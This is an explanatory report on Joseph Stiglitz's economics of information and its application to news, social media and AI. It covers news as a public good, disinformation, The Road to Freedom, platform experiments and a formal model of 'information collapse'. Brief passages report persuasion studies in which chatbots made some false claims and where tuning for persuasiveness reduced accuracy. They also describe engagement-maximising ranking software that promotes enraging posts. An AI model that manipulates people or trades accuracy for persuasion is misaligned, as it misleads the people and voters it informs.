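# Joseph Stiglitz on AI, misinformation and the threat to democracy

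## Why Stiglitz thinks markets undersupply reliable information

Joseph Stiglitz is an American economist at Columbia University. He shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics with George Akerlof and Michael Spence for work on markets in which some people know more than others, and he has served as chief economist of the World Bank and chairman of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers. He has recently applied that work to news, social media and artificial intelligence (AI). He argues that when governments leave digital platforms and AI companies largely unregulated, spreading falsehoods is profitable, people who report reliable news run short of money, and democracy suffers. He made the political case in *The Road to Freedom* (2024) and published a formal model of AI and news in 2025. Both build on the older idea that markets tend to produce too little reliable information even when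 nobody lies.

### News as a public good

Stiglitz argued in *The Media* (2021), a short paper for a conference at the Vatican, that news is a public good. One person can use a public good without leaving less for others, and it is often hard to exclude people who have not paid. Markets tend to undersupply such goods because the producer bears the whole cost but collects only part of the benefit.

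In a hypothetical city of 500,000 people, a newspaper spends $300,000 establishing that the local water company faked its lead tests. Knowing this is worth $10 to each resident, who can buy a filter or press for new pipes, so residents gain $5 million in total. But the paper sells only 20,000 extra copies at $2 each, because everyone else hears the news from a neighbour or the radio. It takes in $40,000 and loses $260,000 on an investigation worth many times what it cost.

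The neighbours' gain is an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Externalities can also do harm. Suppose the water company pays a blogger $500 to write that the newspaper's laboratory mixed up its samples. Parents who believe the article go on giving their children the water, and neither the company nor the blogger bears that cost. The article is disinformation, which is false or misleading content spread in order to deceive. Misinformation is the wider term and covers false or misleading content whatever the intention behind it, so it also takes in the worried grandmother who passes the article on in good faith. (Usage varies. Some researchers keep "misinformation" for the grandmother's kind alone.)

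### Why fully informative prices cannot last

Stiglitz had studied a version of the newspaper's problem decades earlier, in financial markets. In 1980 Grossman and Stiglitz showed, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, that share prices cannot reflect everything worth knowing about a company if that information costs money to gather. Many economists believed that prices already did, but in that case investors would have no reason to pay for the information, and it would never reach prices.

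Suppose the water company's shares trade on an exchange. A share is worth $120 if the lead tests are genuine and $80 if they are fake. Both are equally likely, so the price is $100 if no trader knows which is true. Any trader can pay $5 to find out, and each trader buys or sells one share.

If nobody has investigated, the first trader to do so can profit. If she learns that the tests are genuine, she buys at $100 something worth $120, and makes $15 after the $5 cost of investigating. (If the tests are fake, she sells at $100 something worth $80, and makes the same.) Other traders see the opportunity and pay to investigate too, and their buying pushes the price towards $120. Once it gets there, anyone can tell from the price that the tests are genuine. The traders who paid are now $5 worse off than those who only watched the price, so they stop paying. But if nobody pays, the price no longer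 reflects whether the tests are genuine. It falls back to $100 and investigating is worth $15 again, so the market never settles.

| Average price when a share is really worth $120 | Gain from buying one share | Gain after paying $5 to find out |
|---|---|---|
| $100 (nobody has investigated) | $20 | $15 |
| $115 (the price reveals part of the truth) | $5 | $0 |
| $120 (the price reveals everything) | $0 | –$5 |

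The middle row shows how this problem is resolved. Prices also move for reasons unrelated to the truth, such as a pension fund selling because it needs cash. This noise keeps onlookers from inferring exactly what the informed trader knows from the price, which leaves the informed trader a margin. In the example, the market settles where that margin just covers the $5. Grossman and Stiglitz called this an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

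Their own model puts the matter more exactly. The return on a risky asset is u = θ + ε, where a trader can observe θ by paying a cost c and nobody can observe ε. Let a measure how much traders dislike risk. When some traders pay and others do not, the two groups do equally well only if

Var(u | price) / Var(u | θ) = e^(2ac)

The left side divides the uncertainty facing someone who sees only the price by the uncertainty facing someone who has paid for the information. If the information is free, c is zero and the ratio is one, so the price reveals all of it. With any positive cost, the ratio is above one, so the price must leave some of it out. The amount of noise does not appear in the formula because a noisier market attracts more paying traders until the price is as informative as before. Grossman and Stiglitz proved these results for one convenient case, with normally distributed returns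 and a particular attitude to risk, and offered the general versions as conjectures.

In *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (2025), Stiglitz and Màxim Ventura-Bolet, a doctoral student at Columbia, compare news to a financial market in which better transmission of information weakens the incentive to gather it. By "information ecosystem" they mean everyone who produces, passes on and uses information, together with the incentives that link them. The parallel is good but imperfect, because a trader profits by keeping quiet until she has bought her shares, whereas a newspaper has to publish to earn anything. The newspaper's profit therefore depends on copying being slow or inconvenient, as when rivals need hours to catch up or readers find it a nuisance to borrow someone else's paper, and technology that removes these obstacles also removes the profit.

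Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet concede in a footnote that people may spend too much on information when the reward comes from knowing something slightly before everyone else. The trader above is a fair example, since much of her $20 is a loss to whoever sold to her. The claim that markets undersupply information is strongest for discoveries like the faked lead tests, where most of the benefit goes to people who never pay the discoverer.

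### How advertising paid for news

Newspapers still carried out expensive investigations for a long time because, Stiglitz argues, advertising helped pay for them. Good reporting attracted readers, who in turn attracted advertisers. Suppose the water story brings in $280,000 of extra advertising from supermarkets and car dealers. Added to the $40,000 from copies sold, that turns the paper's loss into a $20,000 profit.

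Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet call advertising-funded news a "peculiar, but workable" solution to the public-good problem. It was peculiar because the money came from firms that had no interest in lead pipes and were paying to reach the audience the news attracted. The arrangement worked because good reporting drew large audiences often enough. In Ethosfera's interview *Joseph Stiglitz on AI and the economics of truth*, Stiglitz acknowledged that the model was imperfect but said it had given the public a lot of high-quality media.

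The advertising model's weak point is that advertisers pay for attention, whatever attracts it. If a celebrity divorce costs $10,000 to cover and draws the same audience as the water story, it makes a profit of $310,000, against $20,000 for the water story. In the 2021 paper, Stiglitz admits that sensationalism always threatened the model and that private ownership let the wealthy spread their own views. He and Ventura-Bolet add that Rupert Murdoch showed entertainment could draw more readers than informative news, and that his Fox network later found loyalty to a political cause more profitable than traditional journalistic standards. The decline Stiglitz describes therefore starts from a golden age whose standards were already fairly modest.

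Stiglitz argues that competition for advertisers broke the arrangement. Social media companies could aim advertisements at particular people, which newspapers could not, and could pass on the newspapers' own stories faster and to the readers most likely to care. He calls this free-riding because the platforms benefit from distributing information but bear none of the cost of producing it. Publishers have tried subscriptions and philanthropy instead, but he thinks these have had limited success. Subscriptions also exclude people who don't pay, even though serving them would cost nothing extra. This is the other inefficiency that economists expect when private firms sell a public good.

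### How falsehood entered the theory

The argument so far has not depended on anyone lying, except the water company. Stiglitz's economics didn't depend on lying either for most of his career. In the early models, people could hide what they knew, but the models assumed that anything they disclosed was true.

The reason for the assumption goes back to 1975, when Stiglitz worked out what happens if people can prove their claims at no cost. The most able worker gets certified to earn more than the average wage. That lowers the average for the rest, so the next most able gets certified too, and so on until only the least able worker remains, whom everyone can identify by elimination. Workers therefore can't hide low ability by staying uncertified, or by lying, since anyone can check their claims.

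The argument fails once checking costs money. Stiglitz and Andrew Kosenko of Marist College explain why in their two-part survey of the field, *The Economics of Information in a World of Disinformation* (2024). If everyone told the truth, nobody would pay to check, and people could then profit by lying. Universal honesty therefore cannot last on its own, for much the same reason that fully informative prices cannot.

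Stiglitz had touched on fraud in a 1992 article with Bruce Greenwald, but falsehood became more central to his public work only around 2017. That November he gave a lecture at the Stellenbosch Institute for Advanced Study (STIAS) in South Africa, most of which reviewed half a century of research on information. His slides, *The Revolution of Information Economics* (2017), include the points that private and social returns to information differ, that compulsory disclosure can raise welfare, and that laissez-faire, meaning little or no regulation of markets, will not work. The newer material was political, and he did not yet have a model to support it. According to STIAS's *Need for new regulation in the information economy* (2017), he called fake news a serious threat to science and democratic society, and complained of attacks on the institutions that verify facts. He also said that market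 concentration, with the media in few hands and companies like Google so influential, affects the marketplace of ideas and even the outcomes of elections.

A few weeks later, in Gothenburg, Stiglitz and his Columbia colleague Anya Schiffrin (2017), in *Fragility of Truth*, listed disinformation as a "new issue" on top of the old one of unequal information. They said those who gain from it include companies with something to sell, politicians seeking election, especially where office brings chances for corruption, and rival states. As evidence against the alarm over fake news, they reported an estimate by the economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow that, for fake news to have changed the result of the 2016 US election, a single false article would have had to be as persuasive as 36 television advertisements. Stiglitz and Schiffrin doubted the assumptions behind that figure, but accepted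 that it was still unclear whether fake news had decided the election.

The 2021 paper combines Stiglitz's arguments about information as a public good and about lying. He suggests that bad ideas may drive out good ones, as bad money drives out good under Gresham's law, but the paper contains no evidence of how often this analogy holds. The argument about business models is more substantial. Platforms earn money from "engagement", the time and attention users give them, and Stiglitz thinks that extremism and division produce plenty of it. The resulting harm falls mostly on other people. He concludes that platforms cannot be left to regulate themselves, because they have no incentive to consider the harm that regulation is meant to address.

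The 2024 survey makes the more careful case for law, part of which concerns disclosure. By the 1975 argument, sellers should reveal everything without being required to, but only if buyers draw the right conclusions when a seller withholds information. Psychologists and economists have found that buyers often do not. The seller also usually knows the facts already, while thousands of buyers would each have to pay to discover them, so it is cheaper to make the seller disclose them. Stiglitz and Kosenko point to American rules that oblige lenders to state their true interest rates and companies to disclose material risks to investors. They warn that firms that dislike a disclosure rule can comply with it by burying the one important risk in a long list of trivial ones, so the law should also standardise the form of disclosure.

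Fraud law targets lies directly, and lying is no longer profitable if the penalty at least equals the liar's gain. This assumes that courts catch every lie; if they catch one in four, the penalty has to be at least four times the gain. It also assumes that a court can tell what is true, and Stiglitz and Kosenko acknowledge that outsiders can often verify information only imperfectly. A judge can have the city's water tested, but it is much less clear how she could test a claim that the newspaper hates the city, and much political persuasion is of that kind. The argument that fraud and disclosure laws can make people better off is therefore solid for loans and securities but weaker for politics. Stiglitz and Kosenko do extend it to politics in the second part of the survey, on people who communicate directly, where they warn that social media can keep alive "harmful fictions" that damage democratic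 debate as well as markets.

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet argue that correcting falsehoods is itself a public good, so markets will undersupply it just as they undersupply the original reporting. Suppose the blogger's false story cost $500, and an independent test of the water that would refute it costs $15,000. Everyone in the city benefits from the refutation whether or not they contributed, so each resident has reason to wait for somebody else to pay. This may be the most useful step in the whole argument, because it answers the hope that more speech will correct bad speech.

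### Whether the state would do better

Governments would not necessarily do better. A market failure means that some conceivable intervention would improve matters, but officials might not choose that one. This is a particular concern with information, because governments are among the main subjects of the news. A ministry that pays for reporting, or decides which reports are false, could do more damage than the free-riding it was meant to fix. Stiglitz himself has given grounds for this concern. In Stellenbosch, STIAS reported, he urged strong right-to-know laws on the ground that governments usually keep secrets "because they are behaving badly".

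Early in the 2021 paper, Stiglitz writes that the real difficulty with public provision is the government's credibility and its incentive to distort, more than inefficiency. He answers that private owners distort the news too, again naming Murdoch, so the comparison is between two flawed systems. He adds that some governments have built institutions that finance or produce news and that people trust. He also insists on legal protection for the right to know and the freedom of the press, though he notes that officials can use libel suits to get around it. To those who object to regulation as such, he replies that the law has always limited some speech, such as libel and false advertising.

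The point about private owners is fair, but readers can still go elsewhere when a single owner distorts the news, whereas under a censor they cannot. The appeal to trusted public institutions matters more, and Stiglitz's treatment of it is thin. He says that the key question is how to create such institutions and keep them independent, and promises to return to it. When he does, he lists what public money should support, such as investigative reporting and training journalists, but doesn't explain how to protect any of it from the politicians who provide the money.

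In the later interview with Ethosfera, Stiglitz named Sweden and the United Kingdom as countries where public media are more respected than private media. His interviewer, Elena Herrero-Beaumont, raised the case of Spain, where government advertising can make up as much as 16 per cent of a media company's revenue and gives politicians leverage over it. Stiglitz agreed that officials can steer advertising to friends and cronies, and said he therefore prefers direct support for public media, with safeguards for their independence.

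## The argument of The Road to Freedom about speech, platforms and democracy

So far, this report has described Stiglitz's efficiency argument for regulation, which is that markets produce too little reliable news. In *The Road to Freedom* (2024), he argues from liberty instead. Opponents usually object that regulation makes people less free, but he replies that it often makes them freer. The title is a response to *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), in which the economist Friedrich Hayek warned that a growing state would make individuals subservient to it. Stiglitz criticizes Hayek, Milton Friedman and what he calls neoliberalism, "the belief in unregulated, unfettered markets".

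He makes the argument about platforms in pieces, across the book, an essay and several interviews. Put together, it runs:

1. A person's freedom consists of what she is able to do.
2. One person's freedom can reduce another's.
3. Some coercion therefore increases freedom overall.
4. Falsehood spread on a large scale reduces other people's freedom.
5. Platforms profit from spreading it, and shape what people believe and want.
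6. Democracy needs citizens who share a stock of facts.
7. Leaving platforms alone therefore makes people less free.

Steps 1 to 3 concern the meaning of freedom, while steps 4 to 6 are largely claims that evidence could overturn. The conclusion that people are less free under laissez-faire also holds only if real officials could write and enforce rules that restore more freedom than they take away, and none of the six steps shows that they could.

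### When coercion adds to freedom

Stiglitz defines freedom by a person's "opportunity set", the options open to them. He objects to the title of Friedman's book *Free to Choose* because someone with very little money has little to choose from. Stiglitz grew up in Gary, Indiana, a steel town, and at a school reunion in 2015 classmates told him that they had planned to work at the mill like their fathers, but a downturn came and they saw no choice except to join the military. No law had stopped them from doing something else. *Case for a More Inclusive Social System*, by the economist Arjun Jayadev (2024), describes this in terms of negative freedom, which is the absence of government restrictions, and positive freedom, which comes from government support. Stiglitz thinks neoliberalism has focused too much on negative freedom.

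By this definition, anyone who reduces your options makes you less free, whether or not they work for the government. Stiglitz likes a line from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin: "Freedom for the wolves has often meant death to the sheep." For example, a factory that is free to pollute can kill someone with asthma.

Stiglitz's favourite example of helpful coercion is the traffic light, which forces drivers to take turns so that they don't all get stuck. But a traffic light benefits even the driver who has to wait, whereas a ban on pollution leaves the factory owner worse off and has to be justified by the larger gain to his neighbours. Most restrictions on speech are like the pollution ban because they leave somebody worse off. In a podcast interview, Chicago Booth Review's *Joseph Stiglitz's Vision of a New Progressive Capitalism* (2024), the economist Luigi Zingales told Stiglitz that nobody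 opposes a traffic code and that the real choice is between lights and roundabouts. Zingales then asked about economic growth, and Stiglitz answered only that question.

Falsehood does not fit the definition as easily as pollution does. The blogger in the earlier example was paid to write that the tests showing lead in the city's water were botched. A parent who believes him can still buy a filter, so strictly speaking her options are the same as before. Stiglitz connects the lie to freedom in two ways. The first is through voting, because citizens' votes determine the rules that everyone lives under. If enough residents believe the blogger, they vote down the money for new pipes, and people who didn't believe him drink the same water. The second appears in his April 2024 slides, also called *The Road to Freedom*, where he describes media owners' power to shape society's narratives as a loss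 of "effective freedom" for everyone else.

The argument from voting is better than the argument that shaping people's beliefs takes away their freedom. It treats a lie as an ordinary externality and doesn't depend on a new idea of freedom. If shaping beliefs takes away freedom, then parents, teachers and advertisers all do so, and Stiglitz would need some way to distinguish them from Rupert Murdoch.

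### Engagement through enragement

The second part of the book is about how people come to believe and want things. Standard economic theory takes preferences as given and assumes people change their minds only when they get better information. Stiglitz thinks every parent and advertiser knows this is wrong. He worries that a few media owners hold most of the power to shape beliefs. He also says that what we call propaganda in hostile countries happens in market economies too, often just for profit.

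In *Freedom for the Wolves*, an essay adapted from the book for The Atlantic in April 2024, Stiglitz writes that social media companies have found it profitable to get "engagement through enragement". Their software predicts which posts each user will click on, share or answer, and puts those at the top. If angry posts draw more replies, the software promotes them, even though nobody at the company asked it to. In The Markup's *How AI Could Undermine an Efficient Market Economy* (2022), Stiglitz called many of the harms of social media "side products of AI trained to maximize engagement". He said that the companies could moderate content when they wanted to, and that he had been told AI could promote social cohesion instead. If so, a regulator could address part of the problem by changing what the software is trained to maximize, without judging whether particular posts are true.

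An accurate report can also provoke anger, as it should if a water company has faked its tests. The platforms' business model therefore favours lies only if they provoke more reaction than the truth or cost less to make. There is some evidence that falsehoods spread more. In 2018 Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral reported in *Science* that false stories on Twitter were 70 per cent more likely to be retweeted than true ones. Their main sample included only stories that fact-checkers had chosen to examine, but a second sample, of stories that no fact-checking organisation had covered, gave nearly identical results.

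Platforms can also show different people different things. One resident might see the article about botched samples while her neighbour sees a post claiming that the mayor has known about the lead for years. Neither sees what the other was shown, so neither can correct it. Stiglitz says that groups now live in "different universes" and disagree about facts as well as values. One reason he worries that American democracy may not last is that Americans don't agree on what is true or how to check it.

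He expects AI to make this worse. In a Q&A for Columbia Business School, he said that AI can increase falsehood and aim polarising messages at particular people, in some cases leading to violence. This is partly because AI makes lies easier to produce. He also thinks that chatbots give more weight to whoever writes most. He told Gioino (2026), in *Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz warns AI's hunger for internet comments could degrade...*, that opponents of vaccines post constantly, while scientists run a trial, publish a paper and move on. He said today's AI cannot recognise that one good paper is enough, and that users will mistake "reprocessing garbage" for careful analysis.

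This claim is too strong. Developers filter the text they train on, then train their models further on answers that people or other models have graded, so a chatbot's answer about vaccines need not reflect how many posts take each side. The danger is more plausible for obscure or local questions, such as the city's lead tests, where there may be no good source.

### Whether more speech cures false speech

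In 1919 US Supreme Court Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the best test of truth is whether an idea can win acceptance in the competition of the market. Defenders of free speech commonly use this view, now called the marketplace of ideas, to argue that the remedy for false speech is more speech.

The legal paper *ChatGPT as the Marketplace of Ideas* (2024) lists three assumptions behind the marketplace metaphor: that more information gives truth a better chance, that ideas compete on equal terms, and that audiences can tell true from false. Stiglitz rejects all three. Extra information does little good if ranking software puts it where few people see it. Wealthy owners are heard more than other people. And behavioural economists have shown that people are less rational than the theory requires. He also argues that refuting a lie is a public-good problem, because it costs money that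 nobody in particular has reason to spend.

In *Information, Communication, and Knowledge* (2025), a set of slides, he adds that speed is part of the problem, because it takes time to assess whether a claim is false. A laboratory might need two weeks to retest the water, and the council could vote before then. This suggests limiting how fast posts spread, and he mentions rules on "virality" more than once in the slides. Slowing the forwarding of every post would not require an official to decide what is true, but it would also slow true warnings, including the newspaper's original story about the lead.

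Stiglitz often argues that since governments regulate ordinary markets when they fail, they should be open to regulating the market for ideas too. The economist Ronald Coase had already observed in *The Market for Goods and the Market for Ideas* (1974) that people treat the two markets very differently, and he saw no good reason for it. But Coase's argument could also support less regulation of goods, since someone who distrusts officials to regulate newspapers should perhaps distrust them to regulate medicines too. There is also a reason to treat the two markets differently. Newspapers can expose a government's bad rules for medicines, but if it writes bad rules for newspapers, it may silence the people who would have complained.

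Part of Stiglitz's programme avoids this difficulty. He told Ethosfera that he wants "a good marketplace of ideas", with more than one public broadcaster and support for a second newspaper in some towns, as Scandinavian countries often provide. These measures add speakers without silencing anyone, so even an admirer of Holmes could support them. The legal scholar Connor Grosshanten (2026), in *The Marketplace of Ideas at the Anocratic Fork*, similarly uses the assumptions behind counterspeech to argue for a positive freedom of speech.

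### Whose freedom wins, and who decides

Free-market critics object that Stiglitz has no principled rule for deciding which freedom should give way when two conflict, and his slides do summarise the regulation of media as "trade-offs, no absolutes". But his texts contain the beginnings of an answer. He says that the case for compulsory vaccination grows with how contagious and how serious the disease is, and that exploiters should usually give way because they gain at other people's expense. Applied to speech, these ideas would most strongly support restricting a profitable lie that spreads fast and does serious harm, such as the blogger's.

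They help much less with political speech, where people disagree about what counts as harm. Stiglitz relies on democratic discussion to strike the balance there. But he also says that falsehood has damaged that discussion, so the public would have to agree on a remedy before the damage is repaired. He raises a related problem in the slides, under the heading "Difficult philosophical problem". Economists judge policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences. If media can change those preferences, it is unclear whether to count the earlier ones or the later ones. He says that society must then decide what kind of people it wants its children to become. He is candid about this, but many readers will not want a regulator to have any part in that decision.

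The critics' other main worry is the state. Ben Sperry (2023), in *The Marketplace of Ideas*, argues that government failure is worse than market failure for misinformation on social media. Zingales accuses Stiglitz of the "nirvana fallacy", comparing actual markets with an ideal government. He made the charge after Stiglitz had left the podcast, but Stiglitz had partly anticipated it by saying that he had pushed for transparency in government and that a strong press makes officials behave better. In the 2025 slides, Stiglitz concedes that the right balance on punishing falsehood is "extraordinarily difficult" to find, and mentions the abuse of libel laws.

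So it is unfair to accuse Stiglitz of thinking governments are perfect, but his reply creates a problem. If a free press keeps officials honest, then rules on the press weaken the check that would make those rules safe. He could best avoid this problem by preferring measures that give officials no say over content, such as independent public media or general limits on virality. But his 2025 slides also list punishments for spreading falsehood.

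Reviewers on the right complain most about Stiglitz's treatment of Hayek and Friedman. According to Law & Liberty's *A Nobel Polemicist*, he calls them "the intellectual handmaidens of capitalists". A review at Econlib, a free-market website, says the book has few hard numbers and makes little attempt to cite the people he criticises. A Hoover Institution review dismisses the book as a polemic.

Critics who say Stiglitz misdescribes Hayek's and Friedman's views have a point on the substance. Neither man believed in markets without rules. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek attacked a dogmatic attachment to laissez-faire, accepted a guaranteed minimum of food and shelter, and said that prices fail to account for factory smoke. Friedman recognised pollution as a reason for government to act. Stiglitz does accept that the two men never intended the damage he says neoliberalism has done to democracy,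 but this doesn't answer the criticism.

Stiglitz's argument about platforms does not depend on Hayek or Friedman. More importantly, it omits Hayek's idea that knowledge is scattered among millions of people, so no central authority can gather it. That idea is a serious objection to any official judge of truth. In his slides, Stiglitz attacks a different idea of Hayek's, that markets evolve towards better outcomes.

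Critics on the left sympathise with his aims. Jacobin's *Joseph Stiglitz and the Limits of Liberal Freedom* (2024) places him in an "odd position" within mainstream economics, as a Nobel laureate who fights its neoliberal orthodoxies. A socialist might well ask why he would let rich people keep owning the media, under regulation, if their ownership is the problem. Stiglitz told Ethosfera that private media are part of free speech, and that the public needs an alternative that the oligarchs do not control. The geographer Danny Dorling found the book's remedies thin. In the later interviews, Stiglitz partly answered this criticism by proposing that AI companies pay for the news they use and that rival newspapers receive subsidies, though he admitted that he was not optimistic that the United States would adopt such policies.

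### Whether online falsehood changes beliefs and votes

In Next Big Idea Club's *A Nobel Prize Winner Dissects American Economics and Politics*, Stiglitz makes his boldest factual claim, that social media companies "largely caused" America's polarisation by enraging people for profit. He is more cautious in his Atlantic essay, where he also blames inequality and uses a television channel, Fox News, as one of his main examples.

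The timing and pattern of polarisation make the bolder claim hard to accept. In 2017 Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that polarisation in the United States had grown most among older people, who used the internet and social media least. Experiments on the platforms give mixed results:

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, published 2023 | Some Facebook and Instagram users saw posts in order of time for three months around the 2020 US election | No significant change in polarisation |
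| Allcott and colleagues, published 2024 | Some users left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the same election | Effects on polarisation and turnout close to zero |
| Piccardi and colleagues, published 2025 | Software moved hostile partisan posts up or down in 1,256 X users' feeds for ten days in 2024 | Feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points out of 100 |
| Gauthier and colleagues, published 2026 | About 5,000 X users had an algorithmic or a time-ordered feed for seven weeks in 2023 | Switching the algorithm on moved some opinions to the right, with no significant effect on hostility between parties |

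The experiment by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues is the most direct test of enragement, because it changed the amount of hostile content and little else. Its result supports Stiglitz, and the researchers compared the change of two points in ten days to about three years of ordinary change in American attitudes. The test by Andrew Guess and colleagues was less precise. Their time-ordered Facebook feed showed people fewer uncivil posts but more material from untrustworthy sources, so the two effects may have offset each other.

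All these experiments changed what a few people saw, while everyone around them used the platforms as before. If platforms have coarsened politics across the whole country over fifteen years, someone who leaves Facebook for six weeks is still exposed to the effects. The small effects found in the experiments therefore do not refute Stiglitz's claim of "largely caused", but they do not support it either.

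The evidence on votes is even weaker. Hunt Allcott and colleagues found signs that leaving Facebook reduced support for Donald Trump, but the result did not meet the significance threshold they had set in advance. Even a significant result would not have isolated the effect of falsehoods, because people who leave Facebook also give up true news and family photographs.

AI persuasion has produced larger effects, at least in experiments. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues had voters discuss an election with a chatbot assigned to support one candidate. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, which is more than political advertisements usually achieve. Opposition voters in Canada and Poland shifted by around ten points. The chatbots persuaded mostly by offering factual claims and evidence,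 some of which were false.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain in a study published in *Science* the same year. Training and instructions designed to make the models more persuasive also made them less accurate, which is close to what Stiglitz fears. But tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point, so his emphasis on targeting looks misplaced, at least for chatbots. In both studies people had agreed to take part and to read what the AI wrote, whereas a campaign has to get their attention first.

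The same technology can also correct falsehoods. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with a chatbot that responded to the specific evidence they gave for it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. More speech weakened false beliefs here, but the researchers had paid for the conversations and instructed the chatbot to argue against those beliefs.

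## How AI could reduce truthful news and increase falsehood

The experiments described so far measured whether falsehood persuades people who see it. In their 2025 paper, Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet work out how much truth and falsehood there would be to see. In their model, news producers create original content, true or false, and live on visits from readers. Some readers can tell truth from lies and others cannot. AI changes four things:

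- The share of readers' attention that goes to an intermediary instead of a producer (λ). If a resident asks a chatbot about the city's water and never opens the newspaper's story, λ rises.
- The efficiency with which information travels (γ). A chatbot that explains the lead tests to her in two minutes raises γ.
- The share of readers who can detect lies (ω).
- The cost of producing a lie, as a fraction of the cost of producing the truth (θ).

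Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet expect AI to raise λ and γ and to lower θ. They think it will probably lower ω too, but are less sure.

Intermediaries can divert attention from newspapers in two ways. The "competitive effect" is the loss of readers to anything else that occupies them, such as a feed of holiday videos. The "theft effect" is the loss of readers to a service that uses the newspaper's own story to attract them. Both reduce the advertising income that used to pay for reporting, but they need different remedies, since making AI companies pay for news would not address the competitive effect. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet think AI makes the theft effect worse. Search engines linked to their sources, whereas a chatbot blends several sources and may not make clear where its answer came from. It may also attribute to a newspaper something the newspaper never published.

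### When lying pays

Suppose six readers in ten can detect lies, and all news is currently true. A true story attracts all ten readers, while a lie attracts only the four who can't detect it. A producer therefore gains by lying if a lie costs less than four-tenths as much as the truth. More generally, when both groups value news equally, producers tell only the truth if ω + θ is greater than 1. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet also allow the groups to value news differently. If v_I is its value to readers who can detect lies and v_U its value to those who cannot, the condition is

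[ω·v_I / ((1−ω)·v_U)] · [θ/(1−θ)] > 1

If the condition fails, lies appear but don't take over completely. As they replace true stories, discerning readers have fewer stories worth reading and spend longer on each. True stories then earn more, until truth and lies are equally profitable. With equal values, the share of lies in new information settles at

P = 1 − [ω/(1−ω) · θ/(1−θ)]^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how readers' time responds to more news. At σ = 0.5, four times as much news gets twice as much reading time. Keeping that value, and six discerning readers in ten, gives:

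| Cost of a lie relative to the truth (θ) | Share of lies in new information (P) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.3 | about 0.59 |
| 0.2 | about 0.86 |

Lowering the cost of producing lies has no effect at first and then a very large one. A chatbot that takes readers away from newspapers also takes them away from dishonest bloggers, so diverting attention reduces the amount of news without changing the proportion of lies in it. The formula for that proportion therefore does not include λ, which represents the diversion of attention.

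Popular accounts omit that this share is stable. The model contains no downward spiral in which disinformation creates demand for more disinformation, although Open Forum's *How AI rots our information* (2026) calls it "economic proof" of one. Any proof from the model also depends on its assumptions. Stiglitz told Ethosfera that society is now in the mixed equilibrium, with a lot of good information and a lot of garbage. Ventura-Bolet worried that society was heading for one with only lies.

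AI seems more likely to lower θ than ω, but neither is certain. Because θ is a ratio, it falls only if AI cuts the cost of lying by a larger proportion than the cost of reporting. AI can search documents and translate interviews for a reporter, but she still has to collect the water samples herself. The blogger can automate nearly everything. For ω, Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet describe a "drone war" between AI that disguises lies and AI that detects them. Stiglitz said in the same interview that the makers of deepfakes were winning.

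Their view of polarisation is less settled. In the 2025 paper they argue that social media increase polarisation by showing people different things, while chatbots reduce it, "for the moment", by giving everybody similar and fairly neutral summaries. In a July 2026 newspaper article, *AI and the Future of Humanity's Knowledge*, Stiglitz and Ventura Bolet warned that AI can give each of us "precisely the information we want to hear". Both claims could be true if chatbots are becoming more personalised, but the article gives no evidence that they are.

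### How truthful news could collapse

The model also tracks the stock of truthful information, Q. New reporting adds to it and time erodes it, since last decade's lead test reveals little about today's water. If nobody lies, the stock changes at the rate

dQ/dt = [(1−λ)·v/c]^(1/(ε−σ)) − δQ

The first term is new reporting, which depends on the value of new information (v), its cost (c) and how steeply costs rise with output (ε). The second term is information that goes out of date at rate δ.

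The outcome then depends on v/c, the ratio of value to cost. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet assume that this ratio is close to zero when the stock is very small, because a reporter who knows nothing about a city can do little to investigate it. The ratio rises as background knowledge builds up, then falls once reporters have found the easy stories. If the stock drops below some level, therefore, reporting cannot sustain itself and the stock shrinks to nothing, which they call "information collapse".

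To draw their first figure they set ε = 1.5, σ = 0.5, δ = 0.75 and v/c = Q³e^(−0.6Q). New reporting then just replaces what goes out of date when

(1−λ)·Q²·e^(−0.6Q) = 0.75

Solving this for different values of λ gives:

| Share of attention diverted (λ) | Long-run stock of truthful information | Level below which it collapses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.18 | 1.53 |
| 0.4 | 4.98 | 2.10 |
| 0.5 | 3.50 | 3.17 |
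| 0.51 | 0 | any level |

Doubling λ from 0.2 to 0.4 reduces society's stock of truthful information by about a fifth. Just above 0.5, the equation has no solution and the stock falls to zero. This collapse comes with little warning, because the stock is still about 3.3 just before it. The last column shows that society also becomes more fragile as λ approaches that point. A recession that closed many newspapers for a few years might do temporary damage at λ = 0.2 but permanent damage at λ = 0.5.

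Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet chose these numbers to illustrate a curve, and nobody has measured where the real threshold is or whether there is one. The possibility of collapse also depends on their assumption about very small stocks and their assumption that all producers depend on visits for their income, whereas a public broadcaster would keep reporting without any visits.

Cheaper lies can also make the stock of truth collapse. In the same calibration, with λ at 0.2 and six in ten readers discerning, lowering θ to 0.3 reduces the stock of truth to about 4.75, and lowering θ to 0.2 reduces the stock to zero. The lies then disappear too, because in the simple version of the model that Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet solve, the value and cost of all new content depend on the stock of truth. In that version, the world with only lies that Ventura-Bolet fears appears only as a limiting case, when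 lies cost nothing or nobody can detect them.

### Whether better transmission makes up for the loss

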